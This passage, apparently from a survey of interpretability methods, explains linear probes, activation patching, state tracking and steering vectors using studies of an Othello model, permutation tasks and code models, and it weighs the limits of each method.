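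Mere damage to the hidden state could not explain this, because the damage would have to produce the right set of new moves in almost every case. The edit also contains no direct information about legal moves, since it aims only to change the probe's output for one square. And the model cannot have memorised the legal moves for impossible boards. The model therefore predicts moves using the board that the probe finds.

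### When a linear probe looks for the wrong variable

Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation for the same model. They asked whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white.

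| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The two sets of labels contain the same information, given whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can read m but can't compute this product. A probe with a hidden layer can, so it did well even with the colour labels.

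This encoding also makes editing easier. Nanda and colleagues turn an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the hidden state at each layer, without repeated small adjustments. This reduces the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction, which erases a disc, reduces the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable. This may be why the linear probe did so much worse than the two-layer probe at predicting the Karel robot's compass direction. Perhaps the model represents how far the robot has turned since the start, or how far it still has to turn to match the output grid. A linear probe could predict either of these well even if it predicts compass direction poorly. However, a researcher who tries enough variables may find one that works by accident,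 so the chosen variable should also pass an editing test.

The Othello model's board representation does not explain all of its predictions. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often become readable in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the board representation still works in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. The model seems to combine a shortcut with the board representation. A code model could do the same with syntax, using the tree for some tokens and local patterns for others.

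### Patching one run into another

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another, and it does not require a probe. For example, the program `x = 3; y = x + 1; print(y)` prints 4, and a second version with `x = 5` prints 6. The researcher runs the model on both, then runs it on the second version again with the hidden state at `y` replaced by the one from the first. If the predicted output moves from 6 towards 4, the model was using something in that hidden state.

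Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, measure the size of the shift with

effect = (D_patched − D_second) / (D_first − D_second)

where D is the log probability of the first version's answer minus that of the second version's answer. If D is 6 in the first run, −6 in the second and 3 after patching, the effect is 9/12 = 0.75. A value of 1 means that the patch completely restores the first answer, and 0 means that it has no effect.

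They used this method to find out how models keep track of a changing state. Their models receive a series of instructions for rearranging a few objects and must predict the order after each one. The task is simple, but many others reduce to it when there are at least five objects, including the evaluation of Boolean expressions. A model could apply the instructions one at a time, with each layer adding one step. It could also combine neighbouring instructions into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on. To tell these methods apart, the researchers change only the first instruction and patch all the hidden states up to a certain token. In a series of eight instructions, the patch would have to reach the following token to restore the final answer:

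| Layer | One step at a time | Combining groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2nd | 2nd |
| 2 | 3rd | 4th |
| 3 | 4th | 8th |

Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step execution in models of several sizes and architectures. Every model combined groups, though some first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. Which of these two methods a model learned varied between training runs.

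This affects what a probe for program states can find. A model that combines operations into groups represents the effect of each group, not the resulting state. For example, two right turns make a half turn whichever way the robot starts out facing. A probe for the robot's direction may find nothing at that token until a later layer, where the group extends back to the start of the program. It is uncertain whether models of real code work this way, because the permutation models were trained directly on the correct state after each step, and the effect of a group of Karel operations also depends on the obstacles in the grid.

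A patch can also change what a probe measures without showing that the model uses it. In their study of English questions, Chen and Chin replaced one verb's hidden state with another's, such as "think" for "see". In 8 of 13 models, this changed two of the probe's distances in opposite directions, as their theory of clause structure predicts. So the verb's representation affects the later representations that the probe measures. Chen and Chin did not test whether the models' word predictions depend on those distances, and they leave that question open.

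### Steering a code model back to the right type

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states while it runs. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, applied it to models filling in missing type annotations in Python and TypeScript code from GitHub. For example, the missing annotation in `def palindrome(s: ___): return s[::-1] == s` is `str`.

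They began with programs for which StarCoderBase, a code model with versions of 1 and 7 billion parameters, predicted the right type. They then renamed variables or types, or removed other annotations, until the prediction was wrong. None of these edits changes what the program does. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a made-up type.

The steering vector for a layer is the average difference between the hidden states for the original and edited programs,

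v = mean(h_original − h_edited)

taken at the last token before the answer. Lucchetti and Guha added this vector to the hidden states for new programs that the model had got wrong. With the 1-billion-parameter model and vectors added at layers 10 to 14, steering corrected 90 percent of the errors caused by renaming types in Python and 75 percent of those in TypeScript. Vectors computed from one language also worked in the other.

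The same vector corrects `dict` in one program and `float` in another, so the model must still be able to work out the type from the edited code rather than simply taking it from the vector. Lucchetti and Guha infer that the unusual names had kept the model from treating the task as type prediction, and that steering makes it do so again.

The success rate may exaggerate the vector's effect. The researchers made edits one by one until the model first got the answer wrong, so in many cases the right type was probably a close second. A small change could be enough to correct such errors, so it is important to compare the vector with random vectors of the same length. The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses a syntax tree or a trace, because the vector represents the difference between two sets of prompts, not a structure that a probe has decoded.

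### When the probe finds the answer before the model can use it

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compare a probe with the model's later layers on the same hidden state. They use 24,300 short Python programs whose result is a single digit. One program starts with a = 3 and b = 4, runs `a, b = b, a + 1` four times and returns a, which is then 5. Each prompt ends with a comment that asks for the value, and the researchers examine the hidden state at the last token.

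The first test uses a linear probe at each layer to check whether the answer is decodable. For the second test, the researchers run the model on a prompt that contains only the closing comment. They insert the hidden state from the original run at the same layer, then run the remaining layers. If the model gives the right digit, those layers can decode the answer without further access to the code. The researchers also subtract the digit preferences that the shortened prompt produces by itself.

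In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the probe first succeeds an average of 10.7 layers before the first layer where both tests succeed. Chen and colleagues call this interval "brewing". Across 16 models, it takes up 24 to 42 percent of the layers. A probe can therefore find the answer well before the rest of the model can decode it unaided.

The exact length of the interval is less certain. A probe is tested at many layers, so it may be right at one of them by luck, and a probe that favours a common digit will be right from the start whenever that digit is the answer. The main findings hold when Chen and colleagues require two or three correct layers in a row, but that would not rule out a probe that always favours one digit. The second test is also strict, because later layers in the original run can combine the hidden state with information from the code. They may therefore be using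 a partial result that they could not decode from the hidden state alone.

The comparison reveals failures that the probe misses. When a program passes its value through three nested function calls instead of one, the share of programs that pass both tests at some layer and end with the right answer falls from 61.1 to 2.5 percent. Yet the probe first finds the answer at about the same depth in the network, so its results alone would suggest that the model handles both kinds of program almost equally well.

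Chen and colleagues also compare loops with the same steps written out line by line, which gives a different syntax tree but the same result. The probe finds the answer at similar layers in both versions, but the model less often becomes able to decode it in the written-out version. To locate the cause, they take 107 pairs of programs that update two variables and copy parts of the model's computation from the loop's run into the written-out version's run. The table shows how much of the loop's advantage each copy transferred, measured by the score of the correct digit.

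| Copied into the written-out version's run | Share of the gap closed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward outputs, layers 25 and 26, from the matching loop | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| Attention output, layer 26, from the matching loop | 10.9% | 0 |
| Feed-forward output from a random program | 29.5% | 0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the late feed-forward layers produce the loop's advantage, at least in this model and for this type of program. However, the matching loop has the same answer as the written-out version, and layers this close to the output may just be writing that answer. If so, copying their output would raise the score of the correct digit however the model had computed it. Comparing with a random program does not rule this out, because a random program usually has a different answer. Copying from an unrelated program that also returns 5 would show whether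 the copied output carries something specific to the loop or only the digit.
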